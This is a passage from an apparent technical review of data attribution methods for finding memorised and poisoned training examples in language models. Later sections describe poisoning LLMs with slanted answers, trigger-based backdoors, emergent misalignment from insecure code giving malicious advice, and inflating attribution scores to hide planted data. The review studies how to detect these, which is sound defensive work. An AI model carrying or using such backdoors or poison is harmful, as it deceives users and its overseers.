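Even an exact derivative can misestimate the effect of removing an example. On a converged least-squares model, MAGIC computes $h_i r_i$, just as the ordinary influence function does, so its estimate for an example with a leverage of 0.95 is also 20 times too small. Testing whether the errors are this large for memorised examples in neural networks would require removing those examples one at a time.

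Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that researchers test attribution methods on subsets because thousands of leave-one-out runs take too much compute. Testing a method on a few dozen examples with high estimated self-influence would take much less, but it would miss the memorised examples that the method had ranked too low.

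### One query for every training example

A single backward pass estimates the effects of all $n$ training examples on one measurement, which suits an auditor who wants to explain one suspicious output. On CIFAR-10, the pass takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is three to five times as long as training the model.

A memorisation audit measures the model's performance on each training example separately, so it needs one backward pass per example. For 50,000 examples, this would take about 17 months on the same processor. Retraining without each example in turn would be faster, because one retraining takes less time than one backward pass, and it would give exact effects. MAGIC therefore saves computation only if the auditor has fewer measurements than training examples.

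In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for many queries. They arrange the effects in an *influence matrix*, with one row per query and one column per training example. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of rows. They choose a small number of combinations and use them to estimate all the rows. Each combination also requires one forward pass through training to find how much of it belongs to each query.

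MAGE chooses the combinations to minimise the total squared error in the matrix, so queries with large effects count most. SPELL chooses them after rescaling the rows so that every query counts equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. Chen and colleagues tested both methods with 500 queries on an image classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. For comparison, they used each backward pass for a single query and estimated the remaining queries' effects from the results.

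| Backward passes | Method | Images: relative error | Images: score | Stories: relative error | Stories: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One query per pass | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 100 | One query per pass | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
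| 500 | MAGIC | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

The relative error measures the distance from the exact influence matrix, and the score is for removing a random 1% of the data. SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the backward passes. MAGE recovered most of the image matrix with 100 passes but scored only 0.34, because a few queries with large effects dominate the total error.

This approach works best when many queries depend on the same training examples, so memorisation is a hard case for it. Suppose every example affects only the model's performance on itself, by the same amount. The influence matrix then has equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An estimate built from 100 combinations of its 50,000 rows can capture at most 0.2% of the sum of its squared entries, whichever combinations the auditor chooses. A real network also has many shared effects, but a sketch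 would recover those before the effects of memorisation.

Gunn's method does not need the queries in advance. It repeats training with the example weights shifted in random directions and records several orders of derivatives each time, including the interactions between examples that an influence function ignores. For a prediction error of $\varepsilon$, this preparation takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much work as ordinary training, apart from logarithmic factors. Each later query takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much work as running the model once.

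An error of 0.1 might be small enough to recognise a memorisation score of 0.5, and achieving it would take around 100 trainings before counting those factors, however many examples the auditor checks. Detecting effects of 0.01 would require an error well below 0.01, and therefore far more than 10,000 trainings.

The guarantee depends on the higher-order terms shrinking quickly, a condition Gunn calls *stability*. In its simple form, stability requires the terms to shrink faster than any fixed ratio. A least-squares example with a leverage of 0.95 violates this form, because each term in the series for its own effect is only 5% smaller than the one before. Gunn found that stability held in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, but this doesn't establish that it holds for examples that a large model has memorised.

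### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by sampling models close to the trained one. They take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting point. At each step, they record the losses on the training examples and the queries. The *Bayesian influence function* is minus the covariance between an example's loss and the measurement:

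$$\text{BIF}_i = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i, \theta),\, m(\theta)\big).$$

An example's effect can be estimated from the covariance between its loss and a measurement, such as the loss on a query, across models near the trained one. The negative of this covariance equals the derivative of the average measurement over these models with respect to the example's weight. If the loss on the example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the query. Lee and colleagues used this kind of covariance to study how a small language model learns brackets.

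A memorisation audit measures each example's own loss, so the estimated effect is minus the variance of that loss across the sampled models. One set of sampled models therefore gives an estimate for every example, without a separate backward pass for each.

In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the method predicted the effects of removing data about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. On a 14-million-parameter language model, it was less accurate than EK-FAC. In a separate timing test, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models, but retraining those models to check its accuracy would have taken too much computation. The results depend on how far the sampled models may move from the original, and Kreer and colleagues do not yet have a rigorous way to choose this distance.

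### Why the estimates do not bound the variance

The removal form of the Efron–Stein inequality needs a number computed without example $i$, such as the result of retraining. The methods in this section start from a model trained on example $i$, and their predictions of what would happen without it still depend on it. The inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the squared effects they estimate can sum to less than the variance.

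The influence function of every training example can be zero even when the prediction depends on their labels. Suppose a straight line is fitted to two points with inputs 0 and 1, whose labels are independent with variance 1. The prediction at 0.5 is the average of the two labels, which has variance 0.5. But the line fits both labels perfectly, so both loss gradients are zero, and so is the influence function of each example. Differentiating through a converged training run also gives zero, because a small change in either example's weight doesn't move the line.

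Actually removing each point and retraining gives a valid upper bound on the variance. If the learner draws a horizontal line when it has only one point, each leave-one-out effect is half the difference between the two labels. The squared effects then add up to 1 on average, which is twice the variance.

The same dependence can affect the tests of these methods. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects for a small convolutional network that had not converged. They measured the actual effects by removing an example and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. If the loss has a unique minimum and training reaches it, the starting point doesn't matter. In a neural network, however, the parameters may still reflect the removed example, and only retraining from the original starting point would show what the model would have been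 without it.

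## How well do these estimates find memorised examples?

A language model can complete a training passage word for word without having memorised it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example prompt "The murder was committed by". A model may continue with "John Doe", a common placeholder name, whether or not it trained on that sentence. Many researchers count a passage as memorised if the model gives a high probability to the second half when prompted with the first. This definition, *extractable memorisation*, also covers stock phrases and other text a reader could guess.

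*Counterfactual memorisation*, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues introduced for language models, is a passage's self-influence averaged over models trained on random subsets. Split the passage $x$ into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$. With log-probability as the measurement, the score is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(s \mid p)\big]_{\text{trained with } x} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(s \mid p)\big]_{\text{trained without } x}.$$

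Suppose models trained on the passage give the suffix a probability of 0.6. If models trained without the passage give it a probability of 0.5, the score is only 0.18. If the models trained without the passage give it a probability of one in a million, the score is 13.3. The models trained on the passage recite it equally well in both cases, but they learned it from that passage only in the second case.

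### Testing the suffix with other prefixes

Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing prefixes instead of models. A passage passes their *prior-aware* test if the suffix is likely after its own prefix and much less likely in general:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are thresholds that the auditor chooses. To estimate $P(s)$, they prompt the same model with many random prefixes from the training data and average the probabilities it gives to the suffix. "John Doe" is fairly likely after many prefixes, so its ratio is low.

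They compared this ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage ended in a name, from "Starlicide", which occurs once in the collection, to "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on everything and retrained it without each passage in turn. The correlation between the two scores was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half the variation in the counterfactual scores. The names varied widely in frequency, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be among equally rare names.

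Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the extraction definition failed the prior-aware test in the largest Llama and OPT models tested. About 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed it, although each occurs only once in the training data.

A passage can also pass the test without being counterfactually memorised. For example, the suffix "Au" is very unlikely after a random prefix and very likely after "The chemical symbol for gold is", but a model that had never trained on this exact sentence would still predict "Au" because it had learned the fact from other texts. The test is therefore better at ruling out common phrases than at proving that the model learned something from one passage.

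### Two models trained on complementary halves

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate counterfactual memorisation from only two models. They split the training data at random into two halves and train one model on each half with the same procedure. Every passage is in exactly one half, so exactly one model trained on it. The passage's score, called the *target reference advantage*, is its log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the other.

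This score is unbiased because its average over random splits and seeds equals counterfactual memorisation for subsets containing half the data. But a single score is noisy, because it depends on one split and two training runs. With two models, the earlier formula for random subsets gives a standard error of about 1.4 times the standard deviation between models. If the log-probability of a phone number has a standard deviation of 1 between models, a score of 13 clearly stands out and a score of 1 does not. Repeating the procedure with ten new splits and averaging the scores would reduce the standard error by a factor of about three.

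Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score only the sensitive part of a document, such as a name or an address. Averaging over the whole document can hide a memorised secret. If a ten-token phone number has an advantage of 5 per token and the other 990 tokens have none, the document's average is 0.05 per token.

They used the score to study fine-tuning on synthetic job applications. In most examples, the model had to copy an applicant's contact details from the file. In a small share, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could only memorise it. When 20 of 2,000 examples (1%) were of this second kind, the model memorised them much more strongly than when it trained on 20 such examples alone.

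The difference came from when training stopped. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues kept the model with the lowest loss on held-out data. When the training data contained only random numbers, this loss was lowest after one pass. In the mixture, training on the ordinary examples kept lowering it for several more passes, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorise the random numbers. A developer who watches only the held-out loss may therefore see steady improvement while the model memorises a few rare secrets.

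Because the score is differentiable, a developer can also train against it. TRAP adds a penalty whenever a token's advantage exceeds a threshold. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. However, the penalised model is trained differently from its reference, so the difference between them is no longer an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore judged the defence by the worst of four scores, three of which do not use the reference model.

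### Using the order of data within one run

A single training run also allows a comparison between models with and without an example, because checkpoints saved before training reached the example come from a model that had not yet trained on it. Tiwari and colleagues note that Lesci and colleagues (2024) estimated causal memorisation profiles from training checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints is difficult because a model's predictions for a passage also improve through everything else it learns between two checkpoints.

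Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, dealt with this by adding a second run. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired 7,814 sets of two documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's original run used the same seed and otherwise the same data, so it shows what the model would have been like without the inserted documents.

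They then measured how much more the inserted document's log-probability had risen than its partner's. The difference was almost zero at checkpoints before the insertion. It jumped once the model had trained on the document, then shrank.

For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 per token, and 21% of that remained at the end of the stage. For those inserted after update 20,000, the effect peaked at only 0.022, but 82% remained, so both groups finished with an effect of about 0.018. The early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher then, but most of it faded. Someone who examined only the final model might miss this and conclude that it forgets nothing. An estimate from checkpoints just before and after an example is therefore a poor guide to how much the finished model still depends on it.

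### Calculating the effect from an analytic model

In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues use a formula instead of training. Their *leave-one-out distinguishability*, like distributional influence, is a distance between the distributions of a model's output with and without an example in the training set. Depending on the distance and the query, it gives the example's influence, its memorisation score, or an upper limit on how well anyone who sees the output can infer whether the example was in the training set.

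They calculate these distributions by treating the network as a *Gaussian process*, which means its predictions at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Infinitely wide networks with random initial weights behave this way. A standard formula then updates the predictions to fit the training labels, and applying it without one example gives the other distribution.

Suppose that, before training, the prediction at some input has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the label noise has variance 0.1. One training example there with label $y$ moves the mean prediction to $0.91y$, and a second copy moves it to $0.95y$. With both copies present, each has a leave-one-out effect of only $0.04y$, compared with $0.91y$ for a single copy.

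Ye and colleagues report that the formula accurately estimated influence, memorisation and leakage for networks that distinguish cars from planes. They also found that an example may affect the average prediction at a nearby query more than at its own input, unless the example lies very close to the other training data or very far from it. But the formula does not account for how a finite network's internal features change during training, so success on a two-class image task is weak evidence that the formula would work for a large language model.

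### Near-duplicates

Large text collections contain many passages that differ by only a few words. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested how such near-duplicates affect self-influence. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records in five versions each: the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of this data.

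| Average for each kind of record | Unique | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the true one (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Compared with records that had no near-duplicates, those that did had about a third of the self-influence, but the model reproduced their answers about five times as well. An auditor who ranked records by self-influence would put the easiest records to extract below the hardest.

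This is a milder form of the masking that exact copies cause. If any one of the five versions had been enough for the model to learn them all, training on random halves would have cut each version's self-influence to a sixteenth of the value for a unique record. It fell only to about a third, which suggests that the model still learned something from each further version.

Meeus and colleagues recommend measuring every training example's influence on a record, not only the record's influence on itself. All these influences were estimated from the same 1,000 models. For a record with near-duplicates, the five largest influences came from the record and its four altered copies. The ratio of the largest influence to the second largest separated records with near-duplicates from those without better than self-influence did.

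The same ratio also revealed copies that nobody had planted. Among CIFAR-10 images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680. Another, nearly identical training image had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

### How reliable is a decision about one document?

Membership inference is a practical test of these scores, because the auditor can check each verdict against whether the document was in the training set. The *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, compares the model's loss on a document with the losses of reference models trained with and without that document. The difference between the two groups' average losses is the document's memorisation score. The verdict is more reliable when this difference is large relative to the variation within each group.

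Researchers often summarise the results by the AUC, the probability that a random member of the training set scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. An audit can have an AUC well above chance and still find few members at a low false-positive rate. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart. The AUC is then 0.76, but at a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceed, only 9% of members exceed it.

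For a long time, tests on language models gave conflicting results. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that Duan and colleagues tried a family of attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and did barely better than chance. Other researchers had reported much higher accuracy, but their non-members were newer than their members. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could separate such groups by their text, without querying the model.

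Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training thousands of models on random halves of a web-text collection. With 128 reference models and a single pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The 1-billion-parameter model was near the bottom of that range, at 0.553. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model to 0.80.

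LiRA's verdicts on single documents were unstable. For many training examples, its chance of a correct identification was close to 50%, and the verdict could change with the seed and the model under attack.

Banaei and colleagues gave the auditor an even better comparison, a run with the same seed and almost the same data. Training once on a document raised its log-probability per token by 0.022 more than its partner's, making each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But with a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceeded, the test caught just 3.8% of the inserted documents. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

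Even these figures overstate how useful the test is if few of the candidates are members. At a false positive rate of 1%, 21% of the flagged documents are false alarms when half the candidates are members, but more than 99% are false alarms when only one candidate in 500 is a member.

The best AUC was 0.566 without a comparison model, 0.603 with the checkpoint from before the training stage, and 0.745 with a run on the original data in a different order. An auditor inside the company that trained the model might have such a run, but an outsider usually would not.

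Documents also gained from the model's training on similar documents. Most of the inserted text came from papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and arXiv papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 per token. Training on a particular paper had a smaller effect, 0.023. A high score relative to a reference model may therefore mean only that the model trained on similar documents. Banaei and colleagues could subtract this shared gain because every inserted document had a partner from the same source.

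The shared gain varied between documents, which made single documents harder to identify. Its standard deviation was 0.029, compared with 0.0075 for the difference between two seeds of the original recipe. Retraining with one document left out at a time would remove this variation and might show each document's effect much more clearly, but it would take a full training run per document.

Repeated documents were easier to detect. The table gives the results for arXiv papers inserted several times, compared with partners that the model never trained on.

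| Copies inserted | Average effect per token | Papers caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. The increase does not contradict the finding that copies lower self-influence. Banaei and colleagues compared a model trained on all the copies with one trained on none, so the copies could not mask each other.

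Results for collections of documents were far more reliable. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the inserted group. Averaging cancels much of the variation between documents, but it cannot show which ones the model remembers.

Fine-tuned models reveal more about their training data, probably because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an attack AUC of 0.88 on a 600-million-parameter model fine-tuned on clinical notes. Two more runs with different seeds gave 0.83, so even an attack's average success depends on which run the developer keeps.

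For ordinary classifiers, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell substantially when developers had taken standard steps against overfitting and few of the candidate examples were in the training data. The ranking remained informative, but the few examples at the very top changed between runs. The paper recommends using the scores for ranking rather than relying on a short list of examples flagged in a single run.

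In image generators, too, a measure can track memorisation on average without predicting it for single examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the training loss curves as an image changes. The average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them. But once a model was reproducing every training image, the curvature at a particular image did not predict how often the model copied it.

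### What a high score does not show

Triantafillou and colleagues note that high scores go to atypical examples in general, not only mislabelled ones. Some atypical examples are useful, as in Feldman and Zhang's image study, so an auditor shouldn't delete everything with a high score.

Whether an example needs memorising also depends on the learner. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each job applicant a portal number calculated from details in the file. The model learned a simple rule for calculating the number within a few passes and memorised almost nothing, but it could not find a complicated rule and began to memorise the numbers instead. A more capable model might have found the complicated rules too, and the same examples would have had low scores.

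A high membership score also doesn't mean that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, and found that 713 of them were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor worried about leaks should therefore measure extraction directly.

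### When suppliers want a high score

Some researchers have proposed paying data suppliers according to how much their examples influence a model, which gives suppliers a reason to inflate their examples' scores. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, showed that a supplier could inflate memorisation scores for image classifiers by altering only its own data, without knowing how the buyer calculated the scores. The attack also worked on substitutes for the memorisation score that take less computation.

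Do and colleagues trace the weakness to accuracy by proving that a learner cannot both answer highly sensitive queries accurately and keep the memorisation score of every possible new example low. The defence that follows from their theorem is a learner with a formal stability guarantee, which limits how much any single example can change the distribution of trained models but may make the learner less accurate.

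Inflated scores would waste an auditor's time on examples that affect the model's output only on themselves. The results for near-duplicates suggest that a supplier who wanted to hide an example could lower its score by adding slightly altered copies. The auditor can guard against this by checking whether several training examples have similarly large influences on the same passage and, if so, removing them together.

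## How well do these estimates find poisoned examples?

Suppose a chatbot starts to disparage a politician it used to describe neutrally. An auditor can take one of the hostile answers as the query and rank the training examples by their influence on that answer. This is called *tracing*, and it relies on cross-influence. An auditor who has seen nothing wrong has no query, so they can only search the dataset with scores that don't need one, such as self-influence. Most experiments with poisoned language models test tracing, which is the easier task.

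### Influence as a test between two groups of models

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example's influence by how reliably we can guess, from one measurement of a model, whether the model was trained with that example. Suppose we train many models with a suspect example and many without it, and record a measurement for each model, such as the loss on the query. We are then given one of these values and have to guess which group it came from.

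We can mistake a model trained with the example for one trained without it (a false alarm), or the reverse (a miss). The lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate forms a trade-off curve. Like distributional influence, the curve can show differences that an average doesn't. Removing one example might always raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but a developer who retrains once would care more about the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would care more about the second.

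Curves can cross, so we can't always use them to rank examples. Panda and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if training consists of many steps that each reveal very little about the example. The curve then approaches the one for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by $\mu$. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, we would recognise 26% of the models trained without the example if $\mu = 1$, and 91% if $\mu = 3$. When the measurement itself is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, $\mu$ is the size of the leave-one-out effect divided by the seed standard deviation.

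Estimating $\mu$ by retraining would take hundreds of runs for each example. The f-INE algorithm replaces them with measurements taken during training:

1. Train a model on the full dataset and pause at regular intervals.
2. At each pause, draw a random batch of other training examples and add the suspect one. Take the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gradient, and average the results. A high average means that a training step on this batch would lower the loss on the query.
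3. Do the same for a random batch without the suspect example.
4. Subtract the corresponding values from a second, auxiliary model, to remove trends that both models share.
5. Treat the two lists of values as the two groups in the guessing game. Calculate $\mu$ at every possible cut-off and keep the value furthest from zero.

The "without" list leaves the suspect example out of the batch, but its values still come from a model that trained on that example, so this procedure doesn't measure the effect of removing it. The values also vary over the course of one run, whereas the definition concerns variation between runs.

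Gradient-based scores can flag duplicated poison. Two identical planted examples have identical gradients, so both can score highly even if removing either one alone would change nothing. However, an example the model already fits well has a small gradient, so it can score low even if the model depends heavily on it.

### How many planted instructions did f-INE find?

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of instructions with example answers, after adding 50 negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The fine-tuned model gave more negative answers on both subjects. For each subject, they used f-INE to rank all the training examples, with ten multiple-choice questions as queries.

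f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted Biden instructions in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarity over training. The poisoned dataset had 1,100 examples, including LIMA's 1,000, so the top 20% contained 220. An auditor who read all 220 would find about 30 of the 50 planted instructions, a precision of 14%. LESS would find 22, and a random selection would find ten. f-INE therefore saves the auditor some reading but misses up to 20 of the planted instructions.

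The f-INE scores were also more stable than those of LESS. Across three training runs, an example's score varied 64% less relative to its mean, averaged over the whole dataset.

Panda and colleagues attribute the better results to f-INE's use of the whole distribution. They describe a subtly slanted story about Biden's childhood that scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. The gradient similarities for batches with and without the story had nearly the same mean, but one set had a long tail of high values. But in the paper's notation, that tail belongs to the batches without the story. Unless the labels are swapped, the high score reflects other examples in those batches.

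### Near-perfect rankings from hidden states

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces behaviour through a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Its method, RepT, describes each example by two lists of numbers. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the start of the response, which shows how that state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its description and the query's.

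Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. In one test, the poisoned examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they were ordinary instructions with a trigger at the start and an altered response, which created a backdoor that worked more than 99% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned. A random ranking would give 5%.

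| Method | Harmful data: top 10 | Harmful data: top 250 | Backdoor: top 10 | Backdoor: top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| LESS | 96% | 24% | 6% | 5% |
| RepT | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99.9% |

The gradient-based methods did no better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that the clean and poisoned examples were too similar for these methods to separate. They also found that short responses have larger gradients, so a plain dot product favours short examples whatever they contain. Normalising the gradients raised the top-ten precision of TracIn, another gradient-based method, from 19% to 92% on the harmful data, but only from 2.5% to 5% on the backdoor.

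RepT's success is weaker evidence of causation than the table suggests. Every backdoor query began with the same trigger as the poisoned examples, and no clean example did. A keyword search for the trigger would have ranked the examples perfectly too, if the auditor had known which part of the query was the trigger. Li and colleagues compared RepT only with six gradient-based methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much RepT improves on a text search. They also checked the rankings against the list of examples they had planted, and didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked ones. An example that resembled the query could therefore score just as highly even if it had no effect on the model.

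A third test put false facts, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, in 100 of 1,000 examples. Between 88% and 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest contained false facts, compared with between 34% and 53% for the best gradient-based method in each case.

### Causes that do not resemble their effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Text similarity can't explain this connection between code and advice. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could trace the advice back to the code.

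One experiment used 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Each example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the misaligned model's harmful answers. The AUC for separating the two groups was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. The gradients therefore contain some information about the connection between the insecure code and the harmful answers, but how much depends heavily on the model.

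Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with no known poisoning. They simplified LoRIF by dropping its curvature correction and computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. This let them process all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They ranked the examples by similarity to a set of 43,469 unsafe prompts and responses, removed the most similar 20%, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest.

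The table shows how often an automated attack got each model to comply with a harmful request.

| Model | All data | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This is direct evidence that removal works, because the models were retrained without the suspect data, using three seeds for each method. Removing a random 20% helped less, so having less data doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, the filter removed about 188,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Reddy and colleagues noticed that the removed examples often contained error messages from failed code or arithmetic told as a story, but they don't claim that these features reduce safety.

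Existing poison filters would miss insecure code in the training data. Some filters detect clusters of examples with the same target label, and others detect triggers with a fixed response. Insecure code has neither, and its harmful effects appear on subjects other than code.

### Do the top-ranked examples cause the behaviour?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to choose queries with a known cause. They took a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the training sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the queries that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. They checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence contained the pattern or fact. They used models similar to GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

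The best results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35% in one text collection and 26% in the other.

These percentages are far above chance, because the researchers searched about 5 million sentences and a fact might appear in only a few dozen. But they are somewhat optimistic for an audit, because the ranking compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on an incorrect one. An auditor tracing a bad output might not have a matching good one, and for two of the four grammatical patterns, ranking by influence on the correct answer alone was not enough.

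Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query. For queries about a country's capital, for example, they often mentioned the city or the country but not both. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two, and 19% named both. An auditor looking for the source of a planted false claim might therefore find many harmless sentences about the same person or place. The study used only one seed for each dataset size, so seed noise may have affected some of the differences.

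The choice of method can also greatly change the ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, hidden states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text embeddings.

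This makes the contrast between RepT and the gradient-based methods less surprising, but it doesn't show which of them measures causes, because Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the rankings with retraining. It also suggests that if an auditor shortlists examples with a fast text search and uses gradients to score only the shortlist, the search may leave out the examples that the gradients would have ranked highest, as it probably would in the case of insecure code and harmful advice.

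### Searching without a known symptom

Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE without starting from an observed bad behaviour. They gave 20% of the handwritten digits in MNIST wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. Accounting for randomness, as f-INE does, barely helped. Averaged over the ranking, f-INE found only 0.05% more of the wrong labels than TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training, and the two methods were about equal on CIFAR-10.

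Self-influence finds randomly mislabelled examples easily, but it can miss planted examples that have plausible labels or copies in the training data. An attacker can also crowd the top of the list with other examples by inflating their scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) inflated the scores of image and text data by exploiting the fact that many methods tend to rate outliers as influential.

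The auditor can instead guess the symptom, as Reddy and colleagues did when they used a general collection of unsafe responses as the target. This can find data that makes a model less safe in general, but it may miss a backdoor whose output the collection doesn't cover.

Another possibility is to look for suspicious queries once the model is deployed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the same kind of sampling as Bayesian influence functions to check whether the loss on an input rises and falls with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. They flag the input if the losses show little of this shared movement, because a backdoor should break the pattern.

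The method separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 in language models, including one trained to disguise the backdoor in its hidden states. On that model, the best competing method reached 0.91.

Defences for image models scored higher when more of the training data was poisoned. Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 0.5 if a defence achieves nothing and approaches 1 if it stops a successful attack without reducing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may be because the attacks were weaker, which left less for a defence to prevent. The scores are also biased upwards because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results.

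Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to change the weights in directions that barely affect the model's outputs on clean inputs, since otherwise it would reduce ordinary accuracy. These are directions of low curvature, where damping shrinks an influence function's estimates most. This may be one reason influence functions did so badly on backdoors in the tests by Li and colleagues.

An auditor can use an input flagged in this way as a query to trace. But the method examines inputs, not training data, so it can't find a backdoor before someone uses it.

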